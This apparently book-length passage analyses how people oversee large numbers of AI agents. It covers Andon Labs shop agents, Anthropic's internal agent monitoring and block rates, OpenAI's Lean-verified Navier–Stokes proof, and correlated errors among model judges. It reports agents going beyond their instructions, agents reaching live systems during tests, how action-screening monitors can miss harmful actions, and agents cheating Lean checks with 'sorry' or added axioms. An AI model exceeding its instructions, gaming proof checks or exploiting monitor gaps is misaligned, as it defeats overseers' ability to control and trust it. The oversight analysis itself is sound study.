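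Checkpoints also make agents wait, and these agents kept generating text while they waited. In one case, customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs staff handle by hand, and nobody had responded for about half an hour. The chief executive agent filled its reasoning with talk of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created dozens of nearly meaningless tasks and notes. A simple robot loses only time when it waits for its operator, but this agent also filled its context with alarmed text.

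In August 2025, the staff could still read nearly every customer conversation themselves, though not all the agents' reasoning and messages to each other. By 2026, Backlund said that Andon Labs skimmed the logs and had models read some of them, and thought it was "probably missing some things".

A person who steps in can also steer the agent further than intended. After Luna had found its attendance policy, staff asked it to assess whether the late employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) says that people shaped this decision as well as carrying it out. Luna was so inclined to please that it may have treated its owners' question as a request for dismissal.

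## A company where agents work more hours than staff

Andon Labs had only a few businesses to watch, but its staff still ended up skimming the agents' logs. At Anthropic, employees throughout the company direct their own agents, which together write far more than the employees could read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how this has changed the company's work in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They combined employment records and logs of agent use with calendars, Slack messages, staff surveys, hiring managers' assessments of candidates, and 17 interviews. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic, one is a professor at MIT and one works at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

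Anthropic had a commercial interest in the results because it sells the agents in the study and was preparing to go public when the study came out. It is also an unusual employer. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one employee described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything".

### Six agent hours for every human hour

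In March 2026, the company's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time, counting both autonomous agents and interactive ones, which an employee directs. By August, the interactive agents alone were working six hours for every hour worked by the people using them. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* keeps the March and August counts separate, but some other news reports treat them as the same.

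Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the study assumed a 40-hour week for each employee instead of timing their work. For the agents, it added up the running time of each agent and its subagents, including time spent using tools but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent and ten subagents that each run for an hour therefore add eleven hours to the total.

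At six times a 40-hour week, agents work 240 hours a week for each employee. If they ran only during office hours, each employee would have an average of six running at once. If they ran day and night, for all 168 hours of the week, the average would be 1.4. So we can't tell from the ratio how many agents a typical employee directs. The ratio also doesn't measure value, since an hour of an agent's work may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

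### Agents that wait for a person

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, or about 40 minutes of waiting for every 10 minutes of work. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

The waiting time is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose an agent works from four to six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning. It has waited for 15 of the 17 hours, or 88% of the session, although nobody was too busy to answer. The 80% may include many cases like this, where the person had gone home. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so it can make sense to open several sessions and let most wait. Danjou deliberately lengthens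 the waits by reviewing several agents in one sitting.

The interviews are better evidence that attention is scarce. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another compared the agents to children, where the one who needs a juice box opened asks as urgently as the one with a cut finger. Hochstein connects this with a paper that Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues published more than twenty years ago on what automated systems need to work well in a team with people. One requirement is a model of what the people are doing and intend to do. An agent without one can't tell whether its question is worth interrupting someone for.

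### More text than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
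| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading comes to about 6.4 million words. An engineer who did nothing but read would get through 9% of it, and one who read for two hours a day would manage about 2%. Much of this text, such as routine commands and abandoned drafts, is probably not worth reading. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and nobody can check code or a contract that fast.

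### Output and quality

The company gets more done. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits per engineer rose 5.1 times, according to Financial Express. Data queries per data scientist and contracts per legal employee each rose 3.1 times, deals per salesperson rose 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter and invoices per accounts employee each rose 1.4 times. Some of these are weak measures of productivity. Groth's commits rose partly because he saved his work more often, and salespeople may close more deals because more customers want the product.

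To isolate the effect of the agents, Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who did not in the same period. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they started. Because the comparison follows the same people over time, the rise can't be explained by the adopters having always been more productive. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers chose when to adopt, and someone about to begin an ambitious project had a good reason to start using agents just then.

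The study looked at several signs that code had later needed correcting or deleting, and found no difference between code written by people and code written by agents. This is somewhat reassuring, but faults are corrected only after somebody notices them, and faults in code that nobody reads closely may take longer to show up. The study also notes that these signs don't capture every aspect of quality. There is even less evidence about contracts, where a badly drafted clause may do no harm until there is a dispute.

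### Managing the agents becomes part of the job

Employees have responded to the large volume of output with meta-work. Hochstein's examples from the study include writing specifications for runs with many agents, giving agents performance reviews, having one agent repeatedly review another's output, and setting up an agent to sort requests from other agents. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

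These percentages count sessions with Claude, so they don't show that employees spend a fifth of their working day on meta-work. A five-minute request for a page that monitors other agents would count as a session, while an afternoon spent reading agents' work without Claude's help would not count at all. The increase does show that people use Claude more to manage Claude.

Some employees' jobs have changed. A product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 it began leaving the writing to AI. Its members now write prompts that describe what a good text is and tests that check whether Claude can produce one.

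The change has been quick. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 of the company's engineers, surveyed in August 2025, said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general prompt while a person supervised. AI did at least large parts of the work on more than 90% of the research, so people were still directing it closely on roughly two thirds.

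### When many coordinators share a company

Employees can manage their own agents well and still run into conflicts with a colleague's. Suppose one employee has agents convert the customer records to a new format while another has agents build sales reports from the old format. Both sets of agents follow their instructions, and both employees may find the work correct, but the reports fail. Lin's root planner could have caught such a conflict, but no single planner oversees hundreds of employees with their own projects.

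Standing instructions prevent some of these conflicts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model screens the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's published rules for this mode block an agent from deploying software to customers, sending changes straight to the main version of the code, or altering shared resources it did not create, but the agent may still send changes to its own branch. Such rules protect colleagues from an agent whose coordinator has never heard of their project, but they don't determine which format the customer records should have.

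Employees also need to see what other people's agents are doing, and the agents need to see what people have decided, so part of the meta-work goes into tools for this. The study describes work done in unlogged meetings and private messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". A practical reason for discouraging it is that an agent can't take account of a decision that nobody wrote down where it can read it. The downside is that employees have fewer places to discuss a half-formed idea without leaving a record.

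Even non-technical employees have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, compile to-do lists and brief them before meetings. These agents save reading time, but like the subplanners in Lin's hierarchy, they may leave something out when they summarise.

People still have to agree on what they want, and this seems to take more time than before. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company roughly tripled in size in that time, which multiplies the possible pairs of colleagues by about nine, and it hired many people in non-technical roles. This growth alone could explain much of the increase. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical employees who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that these employees now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation.

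In 2025, the trend seemed to be going the other way. Engineers told Anthropic that they were asking Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and some missed the contact. Both findings can be true. An agent can explain how a piece of code works, so people need fewer conversations about that. But it can't commit another team to a plan, and when agents finish work faster, the next decision comes sooner.

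### Screening 30,000 agents

Software does most of the checking that people don't have time to do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular figures on how well a company oversees its agents. These would cover the share of agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes, and how often the monitoring flags something.

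Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic system screened every action before the agent carried it out. The system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000.

A billion divided by 47,000 is 21,277, so the system blocked at least 21,000 actions in the month, or about one every two minutes.

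Employees could not have done this by hand. A billion decisions come to about 45 an hour for each of the 30,000 agents. If one in ten went to a person who took 16 seconds to answer (the shortest median time in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues), the answers would take about 444,000 hours a month. That is the full working time of nearly 2,600 people, and Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees.

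The block rate doesn't reveal how good the screening is, because very different systems could produce the same number of blocks. Here are two invented examples, each with a billion decisions:

| | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening that misses a lot | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1,277 |
| Screening that is too cautious | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 20,277 |

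Both systems block 21,277 actions. The first lets through more than half of the harmful actions. The second lets none through, but 95% of its blocks are false alarms that hold up useful work. A change in the rate over time would be just as hard to interpret. If it fell by half, the agents might be behaving better or causing harm in ways the system doesn't detect.

Anthropic has published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The internal system can't have the same false alarm rate across all its decisions, because 0.4% of a billion decisions would be 4 million wrongly blocked actions, nearly 200 times the number it blocked in total. It must be more lenient, or apply its strictest check to only some actions. Either way, it will miss something, as Anthropic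 acknowledges any probabilistic defence does.

A second system reviews some of the records afterwards. It flags one to two cases per 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is at least 47 times the block rate, but the two rates may count different things. If each case is a single action, reviewing a whole month would produce at least a million flags, far too many for people to read. If each case is a whole session, there would be far fewer. The later review probably also looks for milder problems that would not justify stopping an agent mid-task.

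The figures also cover only one platform. In early September, Anthropic added real-time monitoring and stronger isolation after Claude agents reached live computer systems during tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*). Screening every action on the main platform does little to prevent damage that an agent causes elsewhere.

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measures, which would make the figures more credible, but readers may not see all the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used internal data to study a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement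 quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up as well.

### Choosing what to read

An engineer who has time to read only 2% of the agents' output has to choose which 2%, and it is a poor method to read whatever arrives first or answer the agent that asks most urgently. One alternative is to review plans instead of individual steps, since a plan is much shorter than the work that follows from it. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, where the agent first presents its full plan and the user can edit it before approving it. But the agent may depart from the plan, or a sound plan may lead to a faulty result,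 so someone still has to read some of the finished work.

A simple calculation can help to choose which. The benefit of an hour of review is roughly:

(chance that the output is wrong × cost of the error × chance that the reviewer notices it) / hours the review takes

Suppose a contract has a 1% chance of containing an error that would cost $100,000. A lawyer would catch the error half the time and needs an hour, so the review is worth 0.01 × $100,000 × 0.5 = $500 an hour. A chart for an internal meeting has a 20% chance of containing an error that would cost $100. A reader would catch it 90% of the time and needs six minutes, so that review is worth 0.2 × $100 × 0.9 = $18, or $180 an hour. The contract should come first, even though the chart is twenty times as likely to be wrong.

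Nobody knows these numbers exactly. The consequences of an error are especially hard for an agent to estimate because they depend on what people will do with the output. An agent drawing a chart has no information about whether it will end up in a presentation to investors. This is probably why agents are so bad at signalling urgency, and why the choice can't simply be left to them.

With thousands of outputs a week, though, nobody can do this calculation for each one. The employees who set up an agent to sort other agents' requests have handed over part of the choice, as Groth did with an orchestrator. If the sorting agent ranks a serious error low, no one will see it. A person can guard against this by also reading a random sample of the outputs it ranked low. If a reviewer reads 300 of these and finds nothing wrong, the share of faulty ones is probably below 1%, because at 1% the chance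 of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Reviewers need much larger samples to check for rare problems. To show in the same way that fewer than one in 47,000 of the actions that passed the automatic screening were harmful, they would have to examine about 141,000 of them and find no harmful ones. At 16 seconds each, that would take about 630 hours, or roughly a month's work for four people. A company of Anthropic's size could spare the staff, but the people who took 16 seconds in the experiment approved more than half of the unsafe requests, so finding nothing at that speed would prove little. For the check to be useful, reviewers would have to read more slowly, so the company would need either more reviewers or a weaker claim about how rare harmful actions are.

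Even well-chosen reviews become less effective when reviewers rarely find errors. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia says that after months of reliable work by agents, employees learn that their checks seldom change the result. The chance that the reviewer notices an error, which is part of the calculation above, falls over time, and fastest for the most reliable agents.

Choosing what to read takes judgement, and Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. The company is also hiring fewer junior employees, who made up 27% of new technical staff in early 2025 and, more recently, 9%. About a third of the managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI, although the study can't show that AI caused the whole decline. Hochstein worries about where senior engineers will come from if companies stop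 hiring junior ones. The people who now decide which 2% of the output to read learned to recognise errors by writing and correcting code themselves, usually in junior jobs.

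## Ten thousand agents on one mathematical problem

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. An engineer who reads 2% of what their agents write has to trust the other 98%, which would be a poor way to accept a proof because one false step can make the rest worthless. But mathematicians had good reason to trust this result before anyone had worked through the proof.

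### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, without molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity or a blowup. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

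In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million for an answer. Its official problem statement lists four versions, and a proof of any one would be enough to win. Proving A or B would show that the fluid always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down. C and D also allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

The agents proved C and D. As OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, a fluid at rest can develop a singularity under a smooth force while its energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretches like spaghetti, and speeds up as it shrinks. The force has to satisfy this equation, in which *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *ν* its viscosity:

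f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

The terms on the right stand for acceleration, the transfer of momentum, pressure and friction. They become enormous near the singularity, and the difficulty was making them cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

### The run in order

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On Tuesday, 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones and a few other hard problems.

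The agents worked in groups. They could send messages within their group, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B of the problem and others received C and D, so the search covered both possible answers.

The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a fluid without viscosity can blow up even with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to start from. When further training produced a better version of the model, they switched the agents to it mid-run.

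They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance. It finished on Saturday, 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler agents were among the first, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes took about 38 of those hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language for proofs that software can check, and verifying it.

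Lin's hierarchy at Cursor also depended on summaries, and a lost detail could cause a fault in the browser. In the mathematical search, a poor summary could slow progress, but Lean would still reject a false proof.

### Who decided what

People made these decisions:

- which problems to try, and which version each group received
- what tools the agents had
- when to give up on other problems and concentrate on Navier–Stokes
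- when to replace the model
- when to share insights between groups, with Codex helping to choose them
- when to publish

The agents decided which mathematical constructions to try, what to calculate or look up, and what to tell each other.

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, wrote in a message at the time that the proof had needed "very little human input". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who spoke with Bubeck before the announcement, says this turned out to be untrue. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* also reports Bubeck saying that the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. Both accounts may be largely right, since the decisions on the list involve little mathematics but a good deal of steering.

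A team ran this search, but one person with a handful of agents could make the same kinds of decisions, such as giving agents different versions of a question, starting with an easier related problem, and moving agents to wherever they were making progress. The budget would be harder to match. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that they estimated a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

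Many problems don't need thousands of agents. In October, OpenAI released 372 groups of results after giving an internal model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average may leave out failed attempts, which a person would also have to pay for.

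### Eighty-five readers

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take 7,500 hours. Keeping up with the 88-hour run would have taken about 85 people reading without a break, or about 255 people in eight-hour shifts.

The messages were also a small part of what the agents wrote. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens, or some 48,000 per message, and most of this was presumably reasoning and drafts that no other agent saw. At the reading speed assumed in the Anthropic study, reading it all would take 6.5 million hours, enough to occupy about 74,000 people throughout the run.

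Ten seconds is hardly enough to judge an argument about fluid dynamics. Readers without research-level knowledge of the subject could have seen that the agents were busy, but they could not have told whether the agents were right. OpenAI's researchers instead relied on a few visible results, such as the Euler proof, to decide what to do next.

### How a proof checker works

Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean requires authors to write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for software to check every step.

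A small theorem from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, shows the idea. If p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is never negative when x is −1 or more. A proof for Lean might go like this:

1. p(x) equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean multiplies out the brackets and compares the two sides.
2. (x − 1)² is not negative, because the square of a real number never is.
3. x + 1 is not negative, because the theorem assumes that x is at least −1.
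4. The product of two numbers that are not negative is not negative, so p(x) isn't either.

Each step has to follow from the assumptions, an earlier step, or a theorem that Lean has already checked. Those theorems rest on others, down to a few axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Lean's core program, called the kernel, makes the final check. It contains no information about fluids, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first.

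If an author wrote (x − 1)(x + 1)² by mistake, the first step would fail, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, even though finding them may take many tries. The Navier–Stokes proof has far more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same way, so the coordinators could let 10,000 agents search by any method and examine only the results.

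An agent could still try to cheat by using Lean's "sorry" keyword, which leaves a gap in a proof, or by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion. OpenAI published instructions for checking its code with Comparator, a separate tool that limits which axioms a proof may use. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator can also check a proof with additional kernels. Users still have to trust the computer, its operating system, and any downloaded copy of Lean's mathematical library, since somebody could have changed the library's definitions.

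Lean may contain bugs. One reader of Computational Complexity had heard that these seem to show up only in examples designed to trigger them, and another thought a swarm of agents might find one. Checking proofs with a second kernel helps, because two independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug.

Until recently, few mathematicians formalised their proofs, because the work was slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours, and compares this with the 17 hours that GPT-6 Astra took. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many copies of the model may have been working. But even a hundredth of Cook's estimate would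 be about eight months of full-time work for one person.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. If whoever wrote the statement had forgotten to require a smooth force, an agent could have chosen an infinite one, and Lean would have accepted an easy proof of an uninteresting theorem.

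The code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* includes the condition. It proves that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting state and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever with bounded energy. People have to compare this statement, including the definitions behind each term, with Clay's wording. That takes expertise but far less reading than checking the proof, because the statement is a tiny part of the code.

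Experts have since vouched for even longer proofs in this way. In October, an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. In November, two organisations that support Lean and its library certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that no person had read all of it.

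### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

OpenAI published a paper along with the Lean code, but the Lean check covers only the code. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT an argument with a mistaken factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof with the right factors. The theorem was true and Lean accepted the code, but the original argument was still wrong.

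Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One step in the paper limits how large a certain function and its derivatives can get. The paper's version requires control of four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest Lean version requires five, so Lean has checked a weaker statement, with a somewhat different argument behind it. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

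Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating text into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case. But the proof concerns all possible texts, and experts can still compare one paper with one body of code, as they did here.

These mismatches matter most to mathematicians who want to learn from the proof. Anyone who wants to use the four-derivative version elsewhere has to check the paper's argument by hand. The rush to publish makes this harder. Computational Complexity describes Lean's new role as a kind of time stamp that lets people claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Buckmaster, who released related results hours before OpenAI, called one of his own papers "AI slop", according to Quanta Magazine's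 *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

### Whether it was the interesting version

C and D were always valid ways to solve the Clay problem. But most mathematicians study a fluid with no outside force, as Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains, and OpenAI's proof didn't resolve that case. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper on a blowup with no outside force. They left out a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so readers could not check the whole argument at first.

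Mathematicians also value famous problems for the methods people invent while trying to solve them. In a post five days before OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao of UCLA used Navier–Stokes as an example of how a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances (reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, 2026). Lean can't measure this value. Clay's rules leave room for people to judge it, since the institute considers a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize money.

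### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which it cites, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). The two had spent years showing how an outside force can make a fluid blow up. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", which has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result did not meet Clay's conditions.

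The credit dispute is about work that was not yet public. Buckmaster and Alpöge had taken up the same approach using several AI models, and in August they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They kept their drafts in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI started its run after hearing rumours that it later connected with the pair. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer. He also said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

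Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and says the discussion was about who could write up OpenAI's proof.

OpenAI's answer about the data became firmer. On 8 September, it said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, it said it was "categorically" impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the pair's roughly year-long work. OpenAI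 later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that the prompts had no influence.

Outsiders can't easily test any of these statements. An idea can reach an agent through a page it opens, a prompt, a message from another agent, or the model's training. Logs record the first three, so OpenAI could search them, though a search for copied text would miss an idea that an agent had reworded. A model's output doesn't show which training texts shaped it, so to rule out training, OpenAI has to show that the drafts were never in the training data, and only OpenAI has those records. TNW suggests that the dispute could be settled by knowing which products and plans the pair used, whether that data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain.

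The rumour that somebody had solved such problems may also have helped by suggesting that they were within reach, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars. OpenAI says only that the rumour inspired the effort. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* points out that mathematicians consider it bad form to race to finish something after hearing about a colleague's early progress, because people would otherwise have to keep their work secret.

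An independent advisory group has since urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A person with a few agents can keep a similar record by saving every prompt and having the agents note the source of each idea when they first use it. Reconstructing that record afterwards is much harder, even for a small project.

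### Tasks without a proof checker

In mathematics, 9,999 out of 10,000 agents can be wrong as long as one is right, because Lean can check each proof. If 10,000 agents wrote the town council's bus report, the official could end up with thousands of versions and no quick way to find the one with the correct price. Most agents might copy the same misleading web page, and the one that disagreed might be the only one that was right. Tests like those for Carlini's compiler fall somewhere in between, because they cover only some cases.

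A proof checker is useful when people can fully specify in advance what counts as success. Some practical tasks allow this, at least in part. Cook suggests proving that a set of security rules is consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that makes payments automatically) can never create a liability above a certain amount. Lean could establish that a contract never pays out more than $10,000, but somebody still has to decide whether $10,000 is the right limit. One of Cook's readers expects easily produced proofs to help with that decision too, because people can try a statement, see what follows from it, and revise it.

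A wrong turn in the search for a proof mostly wastes computing power, while an agent running a shop may give away the stock before anyone looks at the accounts. A valid proof also doesn't show what the agents did on OpenAI's computers while searching for it. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout, but outsiders have no proof of this that they can check.

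## Agents that check and copy one another

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so a coordinator who can't read everything often asks a second model to check the first. The coordinator hopes that the two models have different weaknesses, so the second will notice what the first overlooked. Researchers have tested this assumption on hundreds of models. In 2026, some of these researchers also put agents into teams to see how they affect each other's behaviour.

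### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose a pile of work contains 1,000 errors, and each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. The first checker leaves 100 unnoticed. If the second checker's misses have nothing to do with the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and 1% of all the errors remain. But errors that fool one model may well fool another. If the second checker misses 60 of the 100, then 6% remain. The general rule is:

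share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Each checker misses 10% of errors in both versions of the example, so testing the checkers separately can't show whether the pair misses 1% or 6%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Helm, with 71 models, and one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The answers matched 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did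 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

The 60% in the example, unlike the 60% on Helm, is how often the second model errs when the first has erred, whatever answer it gives. When two models make the same mistake, they also seem to confirm each other, so the coordinator misses the disagreement that would prompt a closer look if their mistakes differed. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw this effect when one model graded another. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

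*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models, and its result is closer to the figure in the example. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a known right choice. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected by chance. With an error rate of about 8%, adding a second judge would therefore reduce unnoticed errors to about 5%, compared with about 0.6% if the second judge's errors were independent of the first's.

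### Adding more checkers

A coordinator might respond by asking nine models instead of two. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would almost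 never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the shortfall may come from the task, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences.

A vote can even do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best of the 15 answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it. On some problems, no model has the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematical problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17.

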